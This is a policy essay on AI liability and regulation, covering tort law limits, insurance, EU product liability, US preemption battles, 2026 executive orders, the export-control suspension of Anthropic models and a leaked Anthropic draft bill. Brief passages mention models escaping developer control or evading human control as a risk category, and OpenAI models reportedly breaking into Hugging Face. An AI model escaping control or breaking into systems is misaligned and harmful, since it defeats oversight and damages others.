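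Once the potential harm exceeds a company's assets, liability gives the company no added incentive to prevent even greater harm. A company with $100 billion has the same financial reason to prevent a $100 billion accident as an equally likely one that would kill a billion people. Shavell named this problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) and observed that it applies to firms as well as individuals. Some technology companies are worth well over $1 trillion, but much of that value is expected profit, which could disappear after a disaster.

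Criminal liability threatens executives with prison even if their company is bankrupt. According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, senators from both parties have pushed for criminal as well as civil liability for makers and users of advanced models. Andreessen Horowitz objects that founders who risk jail for what others do with a general-purpose tool will be less likely to build one.

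Regulation also has a weakness in Shavell's model: the regulator can't see how dangerous each company is, so it sets one standard for all of them, which is too strict for some and too lax for others. His solution is usually to combine regulation with lawsuits. The standard can then be lower than it would be without lawsuits, and the threat of being sued makes the more dangerous companies do more than the minimum. But if companies could pay for only a small fraction of the harm, lawsuits would add nothing, and regulators would have to rely on the standard alone.

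Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, gave Sacks a similar answer in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (2026). He pointed out that aviation has both regulation and liability. At a Senate hearing in 2023, Senator Josh Hawley had asked him why Congress shouldn't simply let people sue AI companies. Marcus replied that a case can take a decade or more, and several generations of models would come out in that time.

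### Which model caused the harm?

A victim must also find someone to sue. A phishing email doesn't show which model wrote it, and an attacker may have used several. If three companies' models were equally likely to have written it, each company has a one-in-three chance of being responsible. American civil cases usually require the victim to show that a defendant was probably responsible, so the victim would lose against all three.

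Courts have sometimes relaxed that rule. In 1980 California's Supreme Court heard a case about DES, a drug that had injured the daughters of women who took it in pregnancy. Many companies had made the drug, and the daughters could not tell whose their mothers had taken. The court let them recover damages from each manufacturer in proportion to its share of the market. Applied to AI, this approach could make a careful developer with many customers pay for the failures of a careless one with few.

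Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) notes that even when everyone knows which model was involved, the blame may be divided among its maker, a cloud provider, a company that customised it and the user. Suppose a court puts 90 per cent of the blame for $100 million in damage on a penniless hacker and 10 per cent on a developer. Under "several" liability, the developer pays $10 million and the victims lose the other $90 million. Under "joint and several" liability, the victims can collect the full $100 million from the developer. Andreessen Horowitz prefers several liability because it protects startups from paying for harm they only partly caused.

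The developer of a closed model can keep records of what users asked, but nobody keeps such records when people run a model on their own computers. Liability therefore deters least for the releases that are hardest to undo.

### Insurance, strict liability and punitive damages

Shavell (2005) examined rules that make people hold enough assets or insurance before they may do something dangerous. Without such rules, people who can't pay for the harm they might cause do dangerous things too often. Compulsory insurance could deal with this if premiums reflected each company's precautions. In the earlier example, a fair annual premium against a 0.2 per cent chance of a $1 trillion accident would be $2 billion. The $500 million precaution would halve the premium to $1 billion, so the company would now want to buy the precaution.

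The insurer would have to be able to judge the precaution and pay the claim. All American property and casualty insurers together have roughly $1 trillion in capital, and no insurer would risk bankruptcy to cover one AI developer. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from some policies. A law requiring developers to carry insurance would also be a rule before release, because a developer could not release a model that no insurer would cover, and insurers would in effect be licensing models.

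Insurance can't replace liability either, because a company that can't lose a lawsuit has little to insure against. In *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025), Weil and Arnold criticised a draft report to California's governor for suggesting that insurance could replace liability.

Strict liability would remove another obstacle. According to an essay in Noema, victims under ordinary negligence law must prove that the developer failed to take a well-established precaution that would have prevented the harm. A new kind of danger may have no established precaution. Under strict liability, the developer pays even if it was careful, so it has a reason to look for precautions that nobody has invented yet. But the developer would still weigh only a tenth of the harm in the trillion-dollar example.

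Gabriel Weil, a law professor who co-wrote the comments on insurance, has proposed punitive damages as a remedy for that. Courts would charge companies for the danger they created as well as the harm they did, an idea discussed in Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*. Suppose a type of failure usually does $10 million of damage, but one time in a thousand it does $1 trillion. The expected catastrophic harm from each failure is then about $1 billion. If a court added $1 billion to the damages for each small failure, the company would pay for the catastrophe in advance, while it still had money.

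This would restore the missing incentive in theory, but a judge or jury would have to estimate the one-in-a-thousand chance, on which experts disagree enormously. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of more than nine times the actual damages would be constitutional. Weil's award in this example would be 100 times the actual damages, so Congress or the courts would have to change the law first.

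Large damages could also discourage companies from looking for dangers in their own systems, because a safety team's memo about a danger can become evidence that the company knew of it. Ketan Ramakrishnan, who worked with Dean Ball on regulating developers as organisations, stresses how heavily society relies on developers to discover the risks. He calls liability alone "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse" in the Yale Journal on Regulation (Ramakrishnan, 2026). Andreessen Horowitz proposes protecting companies from liability for promptly reporting a failure to the government, which is a sensible answer to part of this problem.

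### Is AI a product in American law?

American courts have only begun to decide whether product liability covers AI, because the law developed around physical goods. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother's case against Character Technologies go ahead. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide after months of conversations with the company's chatbot. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its answers expressed. The company and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Adam Raine's parents had sued OpenAI on similar grounds in August 2025, after Adam died by suicide at 16.

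*How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, from Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, reports that American bills to make software developers generally liable have mostly faltered. It adds that such a law may prove unnecessary, because companies will face much of the liability anyway if courts keep treating apps as products.

These early cases support Sacks's claim that the law already applies pressure. But each involves one known user, one company and a record of the conversations. They give little idea of how a court would handle an attack on a thousand hospitals by an unidentified attacker.

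### Europe's product liability law

The European Union's rules are more explicit. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) counts software as a product and doesn't require an injured person to prove that its maker was careless. The directive applies to products that reach the market after December 8, 2026. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity.

The directive makes defects easier to prove. Someone with a plausible claim can get a court to order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. Courts must make a similar presumption when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim has shown that a defect is likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions. If several companies are responsible for the same damage, each can be liable for all of it. A hacker's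 involvement doesn't reduce a maker's liability if a defect also contributed to the damage.

Even so, it leaves out much of the harm discussed in the debate over frontier models. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, and damage to property or data that they don't use purely for work. If an AI agent wrecked a company's servers, the company would have to rely on other laws. Developers can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence could succeed when a model has an ability nobody expected, which is the kind of case that worries safety-first writers most.

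Accidents during testing may fall outside the directive too, because a company isn't liable if it never put the product on the market or into service. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes the growing argument over who should pay for them. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers split over bringing back AI liability rules* (2026) reports that Socialists and Greens want to revive the proposal, and that one Green member wants it to cover testing and development. A leading centre-right member thinks the AI Act is enough. Altman has floated a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

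Europe has chosen liability in addition to regulation, so it is a poor precedent for Sacks. The two also reinforce each other. If a victim shows that a product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage they suffered, the court presumes that the product was defective. Victims in a country with no such rules could not rely on that presumption.

### Relying on courts while limiting lawsuits

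Anyone who wants courts to replace approval should want them to be able to hold companies liable. Sacks is fairly consistent here, since he opposes exempting the companies from liability. Andreessen Horowitz is less consistent. The firm presumes that users are liable, and it asks lawmakers to consider capping damages and setting a deadline for suing after a product's release. It also suggests that public officials, rather than private litigants, bring cases about AI development. These measures would protect startups from weak lawsuits that are expensive to fight, but a cap would worsen the problem that companies can't pay for the largest harms. Under a $1 billion cap, a company that could pay for a tenth of a $1 trillion harm would be liable for only a thousandth of it, and so would have less reason to prevent it.

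Andreessen Horowitz's models for these limits are the federal compensation programme for vaccine injuries and a 1994 law that bars most lawsuits over small aircraft more than 18 years old. But vaccine makers need the FDA's approval before they sell a vaccine, and the Federal Aviation Administration has to certify a new aircraft design. Manufacturers in both industries got protection from lawsuits when their products were already checked in advance, whereas Andreessen Horowitz wants that protection for AI developers without approval before release.

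Preemption could create a similar gap, because most American liability law is state law. A federal statute that displaced state rules on AI development might also block some lawsuits, depending on its wording. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* says states should keep the power to hear injury claims, which would prevent the worst of this. In its liability guide, however, the firm wants Congress to take the lead on liability for developing AI.

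Sacks's fear that approval would supersede liability has some basis. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled that federal approval of a medical device blocks many state lawsuits over its safety. A year later it let a musician who had lost her arm sue a drug company, even though the FDA had approved the drug's label. The rulings differed mainly because Congress had written a clause overriding state requirements for devices but not for prescription drugs. So Congress could require tests for AI and state that passing them is no defence in court.

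### Between a licence and a lawsuit

*The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes three ways to handle harm from AI agents: lawsuits, immunity in return for audits and disclosure, and a compensation fund that pays victims without assigning blame. A fund would avoid the difficulty of tracing harm to a model, and a levy on developers could pay for it. The fund would do little to prevent accidents unless riskier companies paid more into it.

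Ball's plan would give developers a form of immunity in return for audits by private certifiers. SB 813, a 2025 California bill, took a similar approach but did not become law that year. Developers could shop for the most lenient certifier, as banks did before 2008 when they chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities. Anthropic's proposal to assign evaluators to companies would remove that choice.

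The value of giving developers immunity in return for an audit depends on which lawsuits the immunity covers. Liability works well for ordinary injuries, so immunity would give up a good incentive for an audit of uncertain quality. Liability gives a company only a fraction of the incentive it should have to prevent a catastrophe, so the public would lose less deterrence there by accepting a rigorous audit instead. But the victims would lose their claim to whatever money the company had, unless a fund replaced it.

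Sacks distrusts even voluntary bodies of this kind. In August he called one proposal a "Trojan horse of a FINRA for AI", because he expected it to become compulsory and be used against open models, according to Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026). Three weeks later he called independent audit standards a good idea. The two statements are compatible if the auditors can publish what they find but can't stop a release. Published audits would also help victims show in court what the company knew and which precautions it had skipped.

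Rules could also start light and tighten when evidence of danger appears. Andreessen Horowitz's position allows for this. The firm's *How Should AI Be Regulated?* says policymakers should focus on harmful uses until they better understand AI's "marginal risks", meaning the dangers a model adds to those of existing tools. If 5 per cent of untrained volunteers using a search engine can complete a step in making a pathogen, and 20 per cent of those using a model can, the marginal risk for that step is 15 percentage points. Congress could decide now what result would trigger stricter duties, so that nobody could change the threshold after seeing the result.

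Somebody would have to run that experiment on each new frontier model, and for an open-weight model they would need the result before release. The firm's roadmap suggests that a federal office could test whether models can help with such weapons and whether they can evade human control. It doesn't say whether developers would have to hand over their models. If they could refuse, the company with the most alarming model could keep the stricter rules from taking effect by withholding it.

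## What happened when these arguments shaped American policy?

Opponents of testing rules had allies in the White House from January 2025 and had won important fights before then. Some of their predictions can now be compared with what followed, though nobody can observe what a rejected law would have done.

### Biden's order and SB 1047

In October 2023, President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which set the first binding federal rule for frontier models. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president demand information from industry. Developers had to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 FLOP and share the results of their safety tests, but officials could not block a release. Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal the order, arguing that it hindered innovation, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

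While the order was in force, OpenAI released GPT-4o and o1, and Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These releases are only weak evidence against the claim that reporting to the government stifles innovation, because few models, if any, had yet reached the reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

California's SB 1047 would have required large developers to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued a developer whose model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Andreessen Horowitz said the bill threatened startups and open-weight models, and OpenAI warned that it could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California.

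Governor Newsom gave a different reason for his veto in September 2024. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, and warned that smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. The models that alarmed Washington in 2026 came from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the bill would have covered them. Newsom may still be right about cheaper models, since open-weight developers have been matching the hacking skills of the leading models within months.

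The veto led fairly directly to SB 53. Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, they recommended transparency, and a year after the veto he signed SB 53, which requires disclosure but no tests. Anthropic was the only major AI laboratory to back it, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI and Anthropic have kept their headquarters in San Francisco under SB 53, but that is weak evidence of whether they would have stayed under the stricter bill.

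### The campaign against state laws

Preemption became the critics' main goal in 2025. Because the Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, Congress can set a minimum standard and let states go further, forbid them to add anything, or block state rules without replacing them. House Republicans tried the last option that May, with a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws. Supporters argued that a patchwork of rules would burden startups and help China.

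Amodei called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument" in The New York Times, Quartz reported. He argued that without a federal plan, the country would have neither state rules nor a national policy. The libertarian magazine Reason replied in *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* that his preferred rules would reduce competition and harm innovation, security and consumers. The title overstates his proposal, which was for a federal transparency standard.

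The moratorium failed because many Republicans disliked it too. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had passed a law to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices, abandoned a compromise with the moratorium's supporters. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

The AI Action Plan followed three weeks later. It used discretionary funding to put pressure on states but could not cancel their rules. Republican leaders tried again that autumn to preempt state laws, through the annual defence bill, and failed. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an order against state AI laws. He set up a Justice Department task force to sue states, told the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws, and threatened to withhold some broadband money.

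A president can't preempt state law with an executive order alone. Congress must legislate, or a court must find that the state law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute. New York's Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after Trump's order. The White House asked Congress for preemption again in its March 2026 framework. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) lists parental controls, intellectual property and free speech among the framework's other subjects. At the end of 2026, SB 53 was still in force and the RAISE Act was weeks from taking effect.

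State laws for frontier developers have so far varied much less than the critics predicted. New York's legislature originally voted to ban the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Hochul negotiated the ban away and adopted most of California's definitions instead. A developer that complies with California's SB 53 therefore has fairly little more to do to comply in New York. The prediction has held up better for AI as a whole, where state bills vary far more. Industry pressure probably helped make the two frontier laws similar. If so, the critics' campaign is part of the reason their prediction failed.

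### The order Trump postponed

The administration's confidence in its hands-off approach weakened after Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026. Anthropic gave the model to the government and a small group of companies that maintain important software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. The White House stopped Anthropic from admitting more companies, according to press reports cited in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable, but the government examined OpenAI's early-access programme less closely.

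Officials then spent weeks drafting an order under which developers could voluntarily submit their most advanced models to security agencies up to 90 days before release. OpenAI and Anthropic had indicated support. The Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies fought over who would do the testing. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested a licensing system like the FDA's, and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, rebuked him on social media.

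Trump had invited technology executives to watch him sign the order on May 21. Some were already on their way when he postponed the signing indefinitely. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and said, "I don't want to do anything that's going to get in the way."

David Sacks had called Trump that day. Sacks had left his White House post about two months earlier, but he had attended official briefings on the order earlier that week and reportedly said he would not oppose it. According to a Politico story that Kahn cites, he told Trump that voluntary vetting would work as a de facto licensing regime and slow releases. He also feared that a future administration could easily make the vetting compulsory. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also called Trump.

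Musk and Zuckerberg each run a company that develops frontier models, and in May 2026 both companies trailed OpenAI and Anthropic. The leaders supported the review and their challengers opposed it, which fits the theory that established firms welcome rules that burden their competitors. But the government would have held up the leaders' models first, and the challengers had an ordinary commercial reason to avoid a 90-day wait.

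Not all of Trump's supporters shared the Silicon Valley view. More than 60 of them, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had signed a letter that week asking him to test and approve powerful models before release. In a poll of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, 79 per cent favoured government testing before release, and 87 per cent wanted the government to have the power to block models that threatened national security. An advocacy group's poll may overstate support for its cause, and people often support safety tests when a question doesn't mention the drawbacks. Still, such high support suggests that Sacks won by persuading the president rather than Republican voters.

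### What the signed order says

Trump signed a narrower order, Executive Order 14409, on June 2. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* cites a source familiar with the negotiations, who said Sacks had secured the shorter 30-day window and kept the scheme voluntary when others wanted it mandatory. Sacks and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, had also pushed for the clause on licensing.

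The order's licensing clause is weaker than it first appears. In the text the White House sent for publication, section 3(c) says that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licence. Officials therefore cannot cite the voluntary framework as a source of licensing power, but the clause does not stop them from using a power they already have under another law, and section 5 preserves every department's existing legal authority. Section 5 also says that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not use the licensing clause to fight a government demand.

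The order is just as limited on the safety side. Its hacking test leaves out biological weapons and loss of control. The order sets no standard that a model has to meet and doesn't say what should happen if officials find something alarming.

Other sections follow the innovation-first programme closely. Section 4 directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, the approach Andreessen Horowitz recommends. Section 2 sets up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies can find and repair software flaws together, and calls for officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI tools for defence. Narayanan and Kapoor, who prefer resilience to restricting models, could support most of this.

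According to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*, officials contrasted the order with Biden's policy, which they called top-down, and said that Trump worked "hand-in-hand with American industry". Their description of Trump's approach stopped being accurate after ten days.

### Eighteen days without Mythos and Fable

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June. On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said it could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

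Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department regularly sends such letters to chip makers about particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), but it had never before sent one covering every foreigner in the world.

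*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach a foreign military-intelligence service.

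Both grounds were open to challenge. The department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It had also said in published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use software over the internet is not an export if they don't receive the underlying technology. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that at least some legislators thought it lacked that power. And the military-intelligence regulation names particular countries, such as China and Russia, whereas the letter also applied to Canadians. A legal technology company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada sued to have the letter struck down.

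The government's factual case was stronger than its legal one. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive capabilities gave officials some reason to fear foreign intelligence services. Anthropic said the reported weaknesses in its safeguards were minor and also present in other companies' models. The government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders could not judge who was right.

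Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not have to. S&P Global (2026) reported that ordinary licence applications also go to the State, Defense and Energy departments, but is-informed letters do not need their approval. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had warned the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, adding that CAISI, another part of the department, assesses models. He did not say what CAISI had found when it assessed these two models.

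Lutnick loosened the controls on June 26. Selected American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure could use Mythos 5 again, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that the letter let him change the list of approved users "at any time". On June 30 he lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and cooperate on procedures for its future models, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Lutnick could restore the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or if circumstances changed.

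These terms closely resemble the conditions of a licence. One company accepted ongoing duties in return for permission to sell a product, and an official kept the power to withdraw it. The terms were not set out in a regulation that other developers could read and prepare to meet.

OpenAI went through a less formal version of the same process. It showed GPT-5.6 to officials before the limited launch they had requested, and told them which partners would get the model first. OpenAI called this a short-term step while the two sides worked out a repeatable process. Altman wrote that the arrangement "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal".

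### Why some executives preferred Biden's plans

Many in the industry had given money to Trump because they expected him to leave AI alone. Constantin reports that some executives came to think his improvised regime was worse than Biden's plans, and a comparison of the federal measures helps explain why.

| Measure | Who it covered | What the developer had to do | Could it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
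| Biden's order, 2023 | Anyone training above 10^26 FLOP | Report training plans and test results | No |
| Draft order, May 2026 | Developers who volunteered | Give access up to 90 days before release | No |
| Order 14409, June 2 | Developers who volunteered | Give access for up to 30 days | No |
| Letter to Anthropic, June 12 | Anthropic | Get a licence for every foreign user | Yes, in effect worldwide |

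If each new model had a 10 per cent chance of an 18-day suspension, a developer would lose an average of 1.8 days per model. A compulsory review that always used its full 30 days would delay each model far longer, so the complaint can't be about the average delay.

A company can plan a launch around a 30-day review, but it can't plan around a suspension letter that arrives after customers have started to rely on the model. A hospital that had moved its security work to Mythos 5 would have had to find a replacement that night. A suspension that affects only one developer also gives its competitors 18 days to win over its customers.

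Critics of safety rules had long warned that regulation would drive the world towards Chinese technology. In June a national security measure gave foreign buyers a reason to avoid American models. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and said that Europe needed its own AI.

### Two readings of June

The June episode offers plenty of support to people who distrust official power. A cabinet secretary stopped the sale of two products by private letter, with no public evidence and no review by other agencies. The Department of War had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, which led to speculation that the government was punishing the company. Just Security reports this speculation and notes that it was unclear why officials had singled out Anthropic's models. Whatever the motive, an official who can act this way could use the power against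 an enemy. On this reading, a licensing law would make such power permanent and routine.

Supporters of regulation reply that the officials did all this without a licensing law, using existing powers that Congress had not told them how to apply to AI models. Two days before the letter, Amodei had asked for a legal power to block dangerous releases. After the letter, Anthropic repeated that the government should have such a power, but through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts". It said the Commerce Department's action did not meet those principles.

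The second reading explains the events better. The opponents of licensing had won nearly everything they asked for, including a clause disclaiming licensing, but the clause made no difference ten days later. Without an AI statute, preventing another such letter depends on the courts or on the restraint of officials. The courts may not help much, because the government withdrew the controls within three weeks and a judge may decide there is nothing left to rule on.

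But a statute would not automatically restrain officials. If Congress created a testing agency and left the export laws alone, officials would have two ways to stop a model, and they could use the less demanding one whenever the agency disagreed with them. To answer Sacks's concern, the law would have to make its own procedure the normal route, with published standards and a right of appeal, and limit export controls to actual exports. It would probably also need an emergency power, because the government can't wait 30 days for a report after learning that anyone can turn a public model into a hacking tool.

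Sacks was partly right when he predicted in May that voluntary vetting would become a de facto licence. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they stay outside the voluntary framework, which makes it much less voluntary. But Sacks expected the compulsion to come from a future administration, and it came within a month from the one he was advising. It also came through export law, which his changes to the order had not affected.

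Members of both parties on the committee were uneasy. Gregory Meeks, its senior Democrat, said that private letters to individual companies were increasingly replacing open rules that apply equally to everyone. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. Kessler answered that more regulation did not necessarily mean more national security, but he expected the government to write more rules for frontier models.

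### The unpublished framework of August

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework. On August 3 an official said the agencies had met the deadline but would not tell Axios what the framework contained or who had seen it. Companies had commented on a draft. When the White House presented the final version at a meeting, officials did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so the companies had to work largely from memory.

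Some of the framework's contents leaked. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers only closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. Companies have to keep a model in a high-security environment during the 30-day review, restrict which employees can use it and log everyone who does. Officials from several agencies take part in the review and encouraged companies to submit models nearly ready for release instead of early versions.

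Officials who test a nearly finished model learn more about what the public will get, including its safeguards, but the developer has less time to fix a serious problem before the launch date. The limits on employees also weaken the reply that developers can keep using their models internally and that review therefore needn't slow American research.

The framework excludes open-weight models, as innovation-first advisers wanted, and states that nothing in it restricts such models after release. The exclusion protects startups that build on open models, and it may do little harm while those models are months behind the leading models in hacking ability. But it exempts the releases that are hardest to undo, and a developer could avoid the review by releasing the weights of a model it would otherwise have kept closed.

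The secrecy drew criticism. Fortune (2026) reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favours stricter regulation, said that a rulebook known only to technology companies would not work. Semafor reported that firms that had not been briefed might stay out of the review because they knew too little about it.

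Adam Thierer's criticism is the most telling, because he wrote the standard defence of permissionless innovation. He told Semafor that Trump's team seemed likely to produce something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's had, through a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Opponents of licensing had long warned that large companies would shape the rules in private and leave smaller ones guessing. Much of that happened here under a voluntary scheme, which suggests that secrecy and official discretion can favour insiders even when no law requires a licence.

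OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, but the final version of the framework contained no process for reporting such incidents to the public, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of September 9. California's SB 53 already required developers to report serious incidents to the state, so a law of the kind the White House wanted to displace was filling a gap in federal policy.

The administration's next step, a voluntary accord that Trump and six AI companies signed on September 29, was even lighter. It covered internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Even so, Amodei credited the accord with promoting steps similar to the embedded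 evaluators he wanted across the industry.

### The bill drafted at Anthropic

While the White House was relying on promises, Anthropic staff were showing members of Congress a confidential draft law. Politico obtained the draft and reported on it on October 16. Sacks attacked its compute threshold, but its angriest critics were people who wanted stricter rules.

Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, periodically examine the companies and their models, and report any imminent danger within 72 hours of finishing an assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's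 *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

The numbers come from California's SB 53, which asks developers to deal with "foreseeable and material" risks, but the word "imminent" makes a large difference. A model that could help someone make a pathogen might pose a material risk from its first day, even though the attacker would need a year of laboratory work. If a court read "imminent" strictly, the government could not block that model until the attack was close, long after the model's release.

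Politico also reported that AI companies could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. That rule would prevent companies from directly paying for favorable results, but they could still choose lenient evaluators unless someone else assigned them.

Hashim argued that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was. This is plausible, because the June letter had required no proof of imminent mass harm. A company that had lost its best models to such a letter had good reason to want a high legal threshold. But the threshold in this draft, which Anthropic's staff had set very high, would protect developers from careful officials as well as arbitrary ones.

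The draft would also have overridden some state AI laws. *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026) reported that in June Anthropic had urged Congress not to block state rules unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks. Offering preemption in exchange for federal duties was consistent with that position. The critics objected that states would have given up the power to go further in return for a federal power that officials could rarely use.

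Anthropic at first defended its leaked AI safety bill. A spokesperson said the draft represented the framework the company had been promoting since June and contained "sensible policies". Safety advocates said they were "viscerally angry", and four days after the leak the company said it would revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

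Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections on November 3 and take control in January 2027. Stanton reports that their leaders have joined the calls for AI legislation and could push a bill through, though the White House may resist it. The election result is weak evidence about which AI rules the public wants, because voters were also weighing many other issues and both pro-AI and pro-safety groups had spent heavily on candidates.

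A strict law would also need more than a majority. Most bills need 60 of 100 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a Trump veto would take two thirds of those voting in each house, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone voted. Democrats will therefore need either Trump's signature or a large number of Republican votes. Preemption is the most obvious thing to offer in return, since Republican leaders have failed to get it three times, in the budget bill, the defence bill and the March 2026 framework.

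The wording of any preemption clause therefore matters more than it did when Republicans ran Congress and nothing could pass. A narrow clause might override only state duties that a federal law duplicates, such as publishing a safety framework. A broad one could also stop states from regulating dangers that Congress had not addressed, including new ones.

Amodei said on December 7 that he had not read the draft and that his team had overstepped. He also said that some congressional offices had asked for language reflecting Anthropic's approach, and that the result was less than a formal bill, EconoTimes reports. He has called the clause overriding state laws too broad.

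Congressional offices commonly ask companies for draft language, and a chief executive may well not read it. But Amodei's account is hard to reconcile with the October statement, in which the spokesperson treated the text as the company's own proposal to Congress. His account also leaves unclear what Anthropic wants now. His November essay set out five elements for a law, including far stronger powers than the draft contained, but the company has not published a new text that shows how much state law it would want overridden in return.
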